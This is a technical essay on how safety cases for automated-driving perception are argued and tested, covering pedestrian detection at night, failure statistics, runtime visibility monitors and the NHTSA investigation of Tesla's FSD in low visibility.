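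In the example, the dangerous behaviour is going more than half a second (15 images) without braking. The planner releases the brake when the tracking software reports no obstacle. Suppose the tracker can bridge up to nine missed images in a row. The car then keeps braking for the first nine images of a gap, so a single gap of 24 images stays within the limit and a gap of 25 exceeds it. If the network hasn't yet detected the pedestrian, the tracker has no earlier detection to carry forward, and 16 missed images exceed the limit.

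Every dangerous sequence contains at least 16 missed images, so engineers can set a limit on how often that many misses occur instead of listing every sequence, which would be tedious. The limit is cautious because it also counts harmless cases, such as 16 misses scattered over the whole stop. The backward reasoning ends at the network, because nobody can list all the images in which it would miss a person, so engineers have to measure how often it does.

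Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show how such measurements can lead to an estimate of crash risk. For each hazard, they multiply three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(crash | errors, situation) × P(errors | situation) × P(situation).

The situation might be a stopped car ahead, and the errors are the dangerous sequences of misses. The middle term, the error rate, depends on lighting, weather and similar conditions, so it is the sum of each condition's error rate multiplied by how often that condition occurs. The overall risk is the sum over all identified hazards, plus an allowance for hazards that nobody has identified.

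One worked example covered a single hazard, a car stopped ahead of an automated car travelling at up to 40 km/h. A network detected vehicles at ten frames a second in lidar data from KITTI, which was recorded by day in clear weather. Physical analysis and simulation showed that an interruption in braking had to last at least 0.48 s, or five frames, to be dangerous. The tracker lost a vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row, so a collision required at least 14 misses among the 55 frames of the longest approach.

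| Scenes | Test frames | Missed | Upper bound on misses | Chance of 14 or more misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 490 |

About one approach in 10,000 is dangerous when each kind of scene is weighted by how often it occurs. Salay and colleagues assume a junction every 500 m with a stopped car at each, which gives roughly one collision per 5,000 km. That rate would be unacceptable on a public road, but it is an upper bound based on pessimistic assumptions.

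Although the network missed a smaller share of cars in crowded scenes, these scenes account for almost 90% of the bound because the test set is small. With three misses in only 67 frames, the true miss rate could be much higher than 4.5%. More test data could therefore lower the bound considerably without any change to the network.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent from one frame to the next. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the network is likely to miss in frame after frame. If one car in 1,000 were of a kind the network never detects, the network's average miss rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, but one approach in 1,000 would end in a collision, ten times the calculated bound. Salay and colleagues suggest separate calculations for typical and unusual cars.

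Errors are even less likely to be independent between images on an unlit road. A dark coat stays dark in all 220 images, so darkness can produce a common-cause failure across the whole stop.

### Darkness as a trigger, distance as a limit

At 110 m, the pedestrian is 31 pixels tall and 9 pixels wide in the example camera, by day and by night. This small size is a performance limit that affects every encounter, but it makes the car unsafe only if the reliable range falls below 110 m.

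Darkness can push it below that level. At 110 m, the low beam from the earlier example provides only stray light, and more training can't recover details the camera didn't record.

Darkness alone is too broad a triggering condition, because a person in a white coat may be easy to detect under high beams. The safety case needs combinations such as "unlit road, low beam, dark clothing", each with its own failure rate and frequency. Suppose 30% of encounters fall into this combination, and perception fails in 1% of those. Even if perception never fails in the other 70%, that is three failures in 1,000 encounters, six times the limit of one in 2,000.

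In a safety case, engineers use distance to define what counts as a failure, then measure how often failures occur in darkness. If the failure rate is too high, they can improve the sensors or the network, make the planner more tolerant of errors, or lower the permitted speed so that the car needs a shorter detection range.

### Claims about data, model and test

The four perception requirements depend on further claims about how the team built and tested the network. The table gives examples for the pedestrian on the unlit road.

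| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Training and test sets include people standing 50 to 150 m away on unlit roads, for every combination of clothing, headlamp beam and road surface | Counts for each combination, and a check that no drive appears in both sets |
| Model | The network receives images at full resolution, and training penalises overestimated distances more than underestimated ones | Software configuration and training records |
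| Test | In every combination, perception meets all four requirements in a stated share of encounters | Repeated approaches at 80 km/h, scored by encounter and not by image |
| Vehicle | Cameras, headlamps and software in production cars match those in the tests | Production checks and braking trials with dummies |

The claim about resolution matters because shrinking each side of the image by a factor of three, as TruckDrive had to do, would leave the pedestrian only 10 pixels tall. The claim about scoring matters because an average over images can be the same whether a network occasionally misses each person or never detects a few people.

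A list from Bosch helps engineers look for reasons why such claims might be false. Abrecht and colleagues describe 14 "safety concerns", which they define as sources of weakness in a network, and group them by origin: the open world, the data, the network itself, and the way engineers analyse and evaluate it. The list is based on an earlier one with nine entries.

Tracing a failure to its cause matters because the same error can need different remedies. A network may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat because the training data contained too few of them, in which case more recordings should help. It may also miss the pedestrian because small changes in the image alter its output. Abrecht and colleagues suggest addressing this brittleness by combining several sensors or by adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images. Or the network may have performed poorly at night from the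 start, and nobody noticed because the test report gave only an average.

### Can a complete argument rest on weak evidence?

Critics of safety cases object that a tree can look complete even when the evidence at the bottom is poor. The worked example is vulnerable to this objection because it assumes the car encounters one stationary pedestrian per 100,000 km. If the true figure is one per 10,000 km, the tree looks the same, but the car can be allowed to fail in only one encounter in 10,000, and the same test results are no longer sufficient.

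The allowance for unidentified hazards is another weak point. Salay and colleagues suggest setting it at 0.6%, the share of reported light-vehicle crashes not covered by a US classification of situations that lead to crashes. They acknowledge that their main assumption is that records of human crashes also apply to automated cars. But in the IIHS tests, two cars failed to slow down for a dummy with reflective strips, which make a person easier for human drivers to see. Crash records might list a pedestrian in the road, but would be unlikely to list the strips as a cause.

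Defenders of safety cases reply that a well-built argument makes such weaknesses easier to find. Salay and colleagues follow computer scientist John Rushby's proposal that every step inside the tree should be strictly deductive, so that uncertain generalisations from tests occur only at the bottom, where reviewers know to look for them. Hawkins and colleagues mark the claims that need a separate argument for confidence, such as the claim that the list of dangerous scenarios is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues, whose templates Salay and colleagues discuss, encourage engineers to search for "defeaters", facts that would overturn a claim.

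These measures help a critical reviewer, but they can't replace missing data. Salay and colleagues say their template needs a more systematic treatment of confidence.

### Do requirements on objects fit a network that sees pixels?

A requirement refers to pedestrians, clothing and unlit roads, while a network receives only the brightness and colour of each pixel. Engineers could describe the scene in more detail, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten properties with four possible values each give about a million combinations.

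Describing the operating conditions in too little detail is also dangerous. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the description for a shuttle bus lists only "people", which hides safety-relevant differences between children and adults. They recommend revising the level of detail as engineers learn more about the system.

Since nobody can specify the pixels, Abrecht and colleagues propose using the ODD description to plan where and when to record data on real roads, so that the recordings capture details nobody thought to specify. A hundred night drives will include wet leaves, fogged windscreens and odd shadows. Engineers can then measure a failure rate for each broad condition without explaining every failure. This works for common details, but rare ones may not appear in the recordings at all, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that rare events with severe consequences can matter as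 much as frequent ones.

For depth estimation, the mismatch also affects scoring. AbsRel counts every pixel equally, and the pedestrian at 110 m covers only about 0.004% of an 8-megapixel image. A useful requirement must apply to the pixels that show the pedestrian, so the test data need both lidar measurements and labels that mark people.

### What if there is no separate perception output?

The worked argument depends on a chain in which a network detects the pedestrian, a tracker follows them and a planner brakes. End-to-end networks, such as those in the KITScenes driving test, turn sensor data into a planned path. Their layers pass information as thousands of numbers that people can't readily interpret, so there may be no point at which engineers could check whether the network has "detected the pedestrian by 110 m". The backward reasoning stops at the planned path.

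The vehicle requirement still applies, since anyone can observe whether the car stops 5 m short. Hawkins and colleagues' tree also permits direct evidence at any level, so a manufacturer may support that requirement with vehicle tests alone. But relying on vehicle tests alone takes more work. With separate components, engineers can replay recorded images to a new detector and recalculate the risk, and Salay and colleagues note that most of their argument still holds after such a change. With an end-to-end network, retraining may alter how the car perceives, predicts and brakes together. The engineers then have to repeat the driving tests, in simulation or on a track, because recorded images don't change with how the new network drives.

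Some end-to-end networks also output detected objects or a map of occupied space. Engineers can apply the 110 m requirement to such an output, but meeting it proves little unless the planned path depends on that output. The network might mark the pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them. Engineers could test for this by removing the pedestrian from the network's internal signals and checking whether the path changes.

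A manufacturer can also add a separate emergency-braking system with its own detector and apply the perception requirements to that system. Because it only has to prevent collisions, it can be much simpler than the network that drives the car. But it needs the same 110 m range on the same unlit road, and if both systems rely on the same camera, both can miss a person in a dark coat.

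## What evidence shows that perception holds until the car has stopped?

In the worked safety case, perception may fail in at most one of 2,000 encounters with a pedestrian on an unlit road. Test reports for neural networks usually give instead the share of images (frames) in which the network finds each object. Converting between the two figures requires knowing whether the misses are scattered or clustered.

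### Counting encounters instead of frames

Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and a collision requires ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose that in one encounter in a hundred, darkness makes the network miss the pedestrian in every frame, while in the other encounters it misses 9.1% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is at least 10⁻², 100 million times higher.

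Si, Krini and colleagues also assume independent frames in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*. They calculate that a detector with a score of 90.2% reaches 97.3% if it has to find a person in two out of three frames. But if the detector can never find 5% of people and its other misses are independent, the same two-out-of-three rule reaches only about 94%. The 90.2% is also an average precision, which scores a detector over a whole test set, not the probability that it finds a person in one frame.

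Correlation reduces how much a recording reveals, too. If the misses in any two frames have a correlation of ρ, then *n* frames are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating the miss rate. The stop from 80 km/h in the worked example lasts about 220 frames. With ρ = 0.5, those are worth two.

Testers can avoid the problem by treating each complete approach as one trial. The main result is then the rate of failed encounters, which is the share of approaches in which perception failed to meet at least one requirement. The distance at first stable detection and the longest gap in tracking show how close the other approaches came to failing. Detection is stable once the network has found the pedestrian and doesn't lose them again for longer than the planner can tolerate.

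Two networks that each detect the pedestrian in 90% of the 220 frames can perform very differently on these measures. If one misses every tenth frame, the tracker bridges each gap and the car brakes normally. If the other misses the first 22 frames after the 110 m mark, it doesn't detect the pedestrian until 94 m and fails, because the example allows only 15 missed frames at that point.

Averages over encounters can also mislead. Suppose the distance at first stable detection is normally distributed, with a mean of 150 m and a standard deviation of 15 m. About 0.4% of encounters then fall short of 110 m, nearly eight times the limit of one in 2,000. A useful test report would therefore state the distance that all but one in 2,000 encounters exceed.

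In the keynote slides *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) reports that, in a model of road hazards, overlooking a hazard for one to three seconds had no visible effect on the probability of an accident. This result seems to follow from the model's structure, because the parameters he lists give an overlooked hazard a fixed probability of causing an accident, at most 5 in 100,000, however long it goes unnoticed. For a car that has to start braking at 110 m, a one-second delay uses up 22 m.

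### A stop-sign test with five detectors

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied a test of this kind in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Five object detectors each gave a confidence between 0 and 1 that the sign was there. The average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stay above 0.75.

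The detectors passed easily in clear weather with an unobstructed sign. The table shows six of their failures. The altered sign differed in contrast, texture and colour.

| Simulated conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Stays above 0.75 from about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Dusk, heavy rain and fog, tree hides part of the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
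| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Glare, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

A car at this speed covers about 13 m during a one-second reaction time. In all six cases, if it waited for steady confidence, it would reach the sign having barely braked.

In the dusk case, average confidence rose above 0.75 at 19.55 m, then fell again and didn't settle until 8 m. This instability is stronger evidence of a problem than the shortfall of 0.05 at 25.55 m, where a threshold of 0.65 would have produced a pass. On the clear day with the altered sign, confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached from 35 to 32 m.

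The NIST test's threshold of 0.75 requires at least four of the five detectors to find the sign. If one detector misses it completely, the average confidence can't exceed 0.80, and if two miss it, the limit is 0.60. Si and colleagues point out that a network's confidence doesn't match the real probability that it is right, so an average of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance that the sign is there.

Vassilev and colleagues also recorded two real drives in which a person stood in front of part of the sign. At 10 mph, confidence was high from 28 m to 12 m, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m, and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 m. The detectors agreed throughout, so agreement between detectors is not evidence that the road is clear.

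The study shows which conditions deserve testing, but it can't supply a failure rate because it counts every combination of conditions equally, however often drivers encounter it. Its first 972 scenarios combine three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, and another 1,056 add harsher settings. The detectors were trained on a general photo collection, so networks trained on driving data might do better. The rainy tests, however, were too easy, because the pass mark stayed at 25.55 m even though the study's own formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 m on wet asphalt.

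### How many encounters does a claim need?

If perception fails in a share *p* of encounters, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. Any failures during the test raise the number of encounters needed to establish the same bound.

| Claimed rate of failed encounters | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
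| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,500 | 12,600 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

These numbers apply separately to each condition the claim names. To show a rate below 10⁻⁴ for people in dark clothing on unlit roads, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 such encounters. Ordinary driving won't produce that many. If a car meets a stationary pedestrian in its lane once every 100,000 km, as the worked example assumes, even 6,000 encounters take 600 million km.

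Staged approaches on a test track are much faster. At 20 approaches an hour, 6,000 take 300 hours, or about 38 eight-hour nights, and 30,000 take about 188 nights. But repeating an approach to the same dummy in the same clothing adds little information. If the team uses 50 combinations of dummy, clothing and location, and the outcome depends entirely on the combination, the test contains only 50 independent encounters, and the upper bound is 6% no matter how many nights the team spends on the track.

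A system also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 encounters, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

### Why pooled mileage doesn't supply the numbers

Robotaxi operators have recorded very large mileages, and Popov cites Waymo's figure of 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. A total like this is weak evidence about any one condition. Suppose a fleet records 100,000 encounters without a failure, only 2,000 of them on unlit roads. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000 overall but 3 in 2,000 on unlit roads, which is 50 times higher. If the operator moves to a region where half the encounters are on unlit roads, the overall bound rises to about 1 in 1,300.

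Bayesian inference can combine road data with earlier evidence. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with each result. The answer depends on the prior, and experts may disagree about which one to use. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this dependence. Assessors commit to only a few statements about the failure rate, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

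Popov objects that this method normally works with a single rate for all conditions. He proposes to divide the ODD into operating conditions and calculate the accident rate per mile as

*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of miles driven in condition *i* and *p*ᵢ is the accident rate there. Both are uncertain, and the data update both.

His example shows why the shares matter. Five cars drive a total of 500 miles in five conditions without an accident. Under the prior, 10% of the miles would be in the riskiest condition, but the cars drive 25% of them there. His figures imply that the expected accident rate rises from 2.3 per 1,000 miles before the drives to 2.5 afterward. The expected rate falls in every condition, but the greater exposure to the riskiest one outweighs these decreases. A calculation with one pooled rate would show only a decrease.

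Popov also compares the two methods on a single example with invented figures. With no accidents, conservative inference gives a slightly more optimistic result than his method, so it doesn't guarantee caution. After two accidents in 500 miles, it becomes so pessimistic that he considers it useless in practice. The example still shows a weakness in pooling. Applying conservative inference to each condition separately would remove that weakness, but the results would probably still be too pessimistic after a few accidents.

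Neither approach makes up for missing night data. In Popov's riskiest condition, the prior carries as much weight as about 300 miles of driving, so 127 miles without an accident reduce the expected accident rate only from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles. If a manufacturer treats "unlit road, low beam, dark clothing" as a separate condition but has recorded few encounters in it, the result mostly reflects what the assessors believed beforehand. Dividing the driving into conditions does make the gap visible, and it lets a manufacturer recalculate the overall risk for a new city without repeating every test.

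### Modelling light and darkness separately

Researchers can also use test results for each condition to model the whole manoeuvre. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The system's neural network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones.

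They divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. For each true state, they count how often the network outputs each of the 15, separately for bright and dark images. The controller's response to each output determines where the aircraft goes next. These steps give the probability of moving from any state to any other in one time step, and repeatedly multiplying the matrix of these probabilities extends the calculation over many steps. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centre line or more than 35° off course.

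The next table shows the highest probability of failure over two stretches of 20 time steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting near the centre line and pointing roughly straight ahead.

| First stretch, second stretch | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, bright | 3% |
| Bright, dark | 32% |
| Dark, bright | 37% |
| Dark, dark | 55% |
| Pooled images in both | 31% |

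The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one.

For longer journeys, Watson and colleagues prove a general bound. If the probability of failure in one stretch is at most ε, then over *k* stretches it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 1%, ten bright stretches have a failure probability of at most 9.6%. The stretches' success probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence, provided that ε holds for every permitted distribution of starting states and that an aircraft that gets through one stretch begins the next with a permitted distribution. The same rule covers bright and dark stretches in any order, but the example then needs an ε of 30.6%, and the bound on failure probability reaches 52% after two stretches and 84% after five. Those bounds are far too high to support a safety claim, and Watson and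 colleagues advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt".

In a second example, a simulated model racing car, the bound was 13% per track segment when the track had only right turns and straights, and 74% when it could also include left turns. A designer could respond by excluding left turns from the ODD.

The guarantee assumes that the images for each condition are representative, that the measured error frequencies are exact probabilities, and that the network's errors depend only on the current state and the lighting. The last assumption brings back the independence problem. If a road model has one "dark" condition with a 10% miss rate, the calculated probability of ten successive misses is again 10⁻¹⁰, even if the network never detects people in black coats. To avoid this, engineers would have to treat black coats as a separate condition, which requires knowing about the problem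 in advance.

### Weighting errors by their effect on braking

Standard detection scores also penalize a missed car in the next lane as much as a missed car straight ahead. Several research groups have proposed scores that weight errors by how much they affect braking.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid each missed object. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

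*a* = *u*²/(2(*R* − *ut*)),

where *u* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time. The score for a miss is the highest value reached while it lasts. Take a standing pedestrian, a car at 80 km/h and a reaction time of 1 s. If the miss ends at 100 m, the score is 3.2 m/s². If it lasts until 60 m, the score is 6.5 m/s², almost twice the deceleration assumed for a wet road.

Kaul and colleagues scored perception errors on two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. These errors include false detections, which have their own score. The scores help engineers decide which failures to examine first, but a low score doesn't prove that a miss was harmless. In one recording, the network missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 s, and the score reached only 2.4 m/s². The recorded car slowed and stopped behind that vehicle,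 but a car that relied on the network might have kept going, which would have raised the required deceleration. Kaul and colleagues say that their scores can't replace tests in which the car responds to its own perception.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) also takes injuries into account. It multiplies the urgency of each missed object by the likely severity of a collision, and gives the worst miss 16 times the normal weight so that many easy detections can't hide it. Its formula puts a 40-year-old pedestrian's risk of death at about 5% in a collision at 50 km/h and 84% at 80 km/h. The score builds on *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), which weights objects by speed, orientation, distance, size and potential damage.

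Weights based on time to collision have to match the stopping distance. In Gamerdinger and colleagues' formula, urgency falls from almost 1 at 1 s to almost 0 at 4 s, but at 100 km/h on a wet road, a car has to start braking for a stationary lorry 5 s away. If the score used only this term, failing to detect the lorry would have almost no effect on it at the point when braking has to start. A second term, based on how closely the two vehicles would pass, keeps the lorry's weight high.

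Before weighting errors, testers must decide which objects count. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) proposes a cautious rule for motorways. An object counts if, under worst-case assumptions about its behaviour, it could change which paths are safe for the car, given the car's reaction time and guaranteed braking. Public datasets use simpler rules. KITTI scores only objects above a certain height in the image, and nuScenes labels an object only if it returned sensor points. Such rules can exclude a distant pedestrian in dark clothing from the test, in which case missing that person does not lower the network's score.

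### What simulated nights can add

Simulation can produce thousands of night-time encounters in a day, without risk to anyone. But Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator, CARLA, doesn't produce photorealistic images, simplifies the weather and leaves out motion blur at speed, which is worst at night, when exposures are long. In the glare case, they also set the sun 10° below the horizon, where a real sun couldn't shine into the lens. They treat the same setting as night in other scenarios.

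Failures in simulation are still useful because engineers can try to reproduce them on a track, but successes are weaker evidence. Popov considers accidents that a simulator misses particularly problematic and argues that a credible safety assessment based on simulation must estimate and allow for such flaws.

The real failure rate is at most the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce plus the rate of those it can't. Suppose a team runs 30,000 independent simulated encounters without a failure, which bounds the first rate at one in 10,000. The team also makes 300 independent approaches on a real unlit road without a failure, which bounds the second rate at one in 100. The bound on the total is then about one in 100, and more simulated encounters would barely change it.

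## Can the car tell in time that it cannot see?

No test programme covers every case of fog, low sun or a dirty windscreen that a car will meet. Manufacturers therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks during driving whether perception is still trustworthy. If it finds a problem, the car can warn the driver, slow down or stop. The monitor has to detect the problem while there is still enough clear road ahead to respond, using only the sensors' own data.

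### Checking the image

The simplest monitors measure image quality. Software can count saturated pixels, measure sharpness and contrast, and read the camera's exposure time and gain. These checks can detect a blocked lens or sun glare that whites out half the picture.

They work less well when the loss grows with distance. In fog, an object keeps only a fraction

e^(−3*z*/*V*)

of its contrast with the background, where *z* is its distance and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If *V* is 200 m, a car 20 m ahead keeps 74% of its contrast, but a car 110 m ahead keeps only 19%. An image full of nearby surfaces can therefore look acceptable on average. A better check measures how quickly the lane markings fade with distance and calculates *V* from that.

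Darkness is harder to judge because an unlit road produces a mostly black image every night. A monitor that rejected black images would rule out night driving.

### Checking the network

Detection networks usually give each object they find a confidence score. A pedestrian the network misses gets no score, so low confidence can't reveal the miss.

Depth networks give a value for every pixel, which allows a more complete check. Engineers can train such a network to estimate its own typical error σ along with the depth *ẑ*, by minimising

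*L* = (*ẑ* − *z*)²/(2σ²) + ln σ,

where *z* is the true depth. A large σ reduces the penalty for a wrong depth, but the second term makes a large σ costly in itself. For a given error, the sum is smallest when σ equals the size of that error, so the network learns how large its errors usually are for similar pixels. But it learns this from the same lidar labels as the depth. If the labels end at 80 m, σ is as much of a guess beyond 80 m as the depth is.

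Another method runs several networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but this fails when the networks make the same mistake. The KITScenes averages suggest that MapAnything and Depth Anything 3 give nearly the same distance for surfaces 135 m away, but both estimates are roughly half the true distance.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. One common version takes the list of numbers *x* that an inner layer of the network produces for an image and calculates

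*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

Here μ is the average of those lists over the training images, and the matrix Σ describes how the lists vary. *D* is large if the image differs from the average in ways that training images rarely do. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold.

Choosing that threshold is difficult because the car checks often. Suppose the scores of good and degraded images are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and degraded images score 3 higher on average. A threshold that catches 95% of degraded images also flags 8.8% of good ones. At one check a second, that is a false alarm every 11 s on average. If the manufacturer accepts only one false alarm in ten hours, the threshold has to be higher and catches just 15% of degraded images. Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out some false ones, but leaves the car with less clear road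 ahead when it responds.

Unfamiliar images aren't always dangerous. A strangely painted building may produce a high unfamiliarity score even though the network detects everything on the road correctly. Familiar images can also be dangerous, because an unlit road with an invisible pedestrian looks just like an empty unlit road, which is one of the most familiar images in a night-time training set.

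### Comparing sensors and checking landmarks

If radar shows something solid 90 m ahead and the camera shows an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. The car can brake as a precaution while it gathers more data. But radar also picks up echoes from bridges and manhole covers, so a car that braked at every disagreement would often brake needlessly. Comparing the sensors also doesn't help if both miss the object. Two cameras behind the same windscreen are a particularly weak check on each other, because they look through the same fog and often the same dirt.

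Landmarks allow a more direct test of range. A car with a detailed map and an accurate position can calculate the distance to the next road sign. If the network usually detects such signs at 150 m but today detects them at 90 m, its reliable range has probably shrunk. The monitor can also use the map to compare estimated with true distance as the car approaches a single object, which would reveal the compression of large distances that makes time to collision look too long.

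This check also takes time. If the distance at first detection varies by 15 m from sign to sign, one late detection means little. Averaging five signs reduces the uncertainty to about 7 m, but with a sign every 200 m that takes a kilometre, or 45 s at 80 km/h, and a car can enter a fog bank between two signs.

Road signs are also too easy to see at night to be good test objects. Their surface reflects headlamp light straight back towards the car, while a pedestrian's dark coat absorbs most of it. Detecting a sign at 150 m is therefore no evidence that the network would detect a pedestrian at 110 m. Tree trunks and unpainted posts would be better, although fewer maps contain them.

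### An object that leaves no trace

The hardest case for any monitor is an object that barely changes the image. In the earlier high-beam example, a pixel collected 36 photons from a dark trouser leg 100 m away and 54 from the hedge behind it. If only a hundredth as much light reaches the leg and hedge on low beam, the counts fall to 0.36 and 0.54, while the read noise is still 5.

A pedestrian at that distance covers about 340 pixels. Even if software were given the person's exact position and compared all 340 pixels with as many pixels of hedge, the difference would be less than half the noise. With a threshold that gives a false alarm in 1% of images, the software would flag the pedestrian in about 3%. Adding up successive images would help only if the software could align them on the pedestrian's outline, which it hasn't found.

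A monitor can check how far away a dark object would be visible if one were there. It can't rely on signs of a missed pedestrian, because the image contains almost none. If the image shows no texture or markings on the road surface beyond 60 m, for example, the monitor can treat everything past that point as unseen, following the principle of assured clear distance. Because the monitor outputs a distance instead of a simple alarm, the car can lower its speed as visibility falls.

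Even this check relies on assumptions about the darkest object the car has to see. A coat as bright as the road may not stand out against it, even when the road surface is visible.

### The time budget

Suppose the cameras suddenly go blind. The car still has the stretch of road that it saw clearly in the last good image, and it must react and stop within that stretch. The reliable range *R* before the failure therefore has to satisfy

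*R* ≥ *v*(*t*_m + *t*_h) + *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *t*_m is the monitor's delay and *t*_h is the time for a handover. The last two terms are the stopping distance. The formula assumes that nobody enters the stretch from the side in the meantime, so it is optimistic.

With a ten-second handover at 100 km/h, the car travels 278 m before braking starts. The table gives the total distance for four responses. Each row includes one second for the monitor and one second of reaction before braking. Firm braking is 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3.5 m/s² on a wet one, and gentle braking is 2 m/s².

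| Response at 100 km/h | Dry road | Wet road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car brakes firmly by itself | 133 m | 166 m |
| Car brakes gently by itself | 248 m | 248 m |
| Car brakes gently, driver takes over after 10 s and brakes firmly | 244 m | 248 m |
| Car keeps its speed, driver takes over after 10 s and brakes firmly | 410 m | 444 m |

If a perception system is reliable out to 150 m, the monitor and the handover together can take only 1.6 s on a dry road. If the monitor takes one second and the handover takes ten seconds at constant speed, a car with the same system could drive no faster than about 41 km/h.

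Slowing down during the request avoids most of the extra distance. Ten seconds into the third response, the car has slowed to 35 km/h, so the driver takes over in an easier situation. If the driver doesn't respond, the car keeps slowing to a stop.

Whether the driver can help also depends on what went wrong. If dirt covers a camera, the driver probably still has a clear view through the windscreen. In dense fog, the driver may see no further than the camera did, and someone who has been reading needs time to work out what is happening, so handing over control mainly transfers responsibility to the driver.

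Stopping is also risky, especially on a motorway in fog, where a driver approaching from behind at 100 km/h may see only 60 m ahead, much less than the stopping distance. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer, but the car must be able to see the shoulder. The car has more options if it starts slowing before it loses all visibility.

At Level 2, the time budget officially includes no handover, because the driver is supposed to be watching already. But a driver who relies on the warning still needs time to react and brake. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a driver who reacts within one second needs the warning at least 3.8 s before reaching a stationary car to be able to stop. If the driver takes 2.5 s to react, the warning must come at least 5.3 s before.

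### The NHTSA investigation of Tesla

A US investigation concerns a monitor of this kind in millions of cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, which Tesla considers sufficient. The company began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

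NHTSA's defects office opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The NHTSA documents closing the evaluation and opening the analysis are both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The estimated number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3,203,754.

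NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in low visibility covers nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 and the victim was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

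Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, according to Tesla's own analysis. NHTSA doubts that the update solves the problem. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

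Nine crashes don't give a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. A crash count also leaves out the times the monitor worked and the times it failed with nothing in the way.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July with 24 numbered requests, asks for much of the missing information. It asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help relate the number of crashes to the distance driven. It also asks how far away the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately they measure relative speed.

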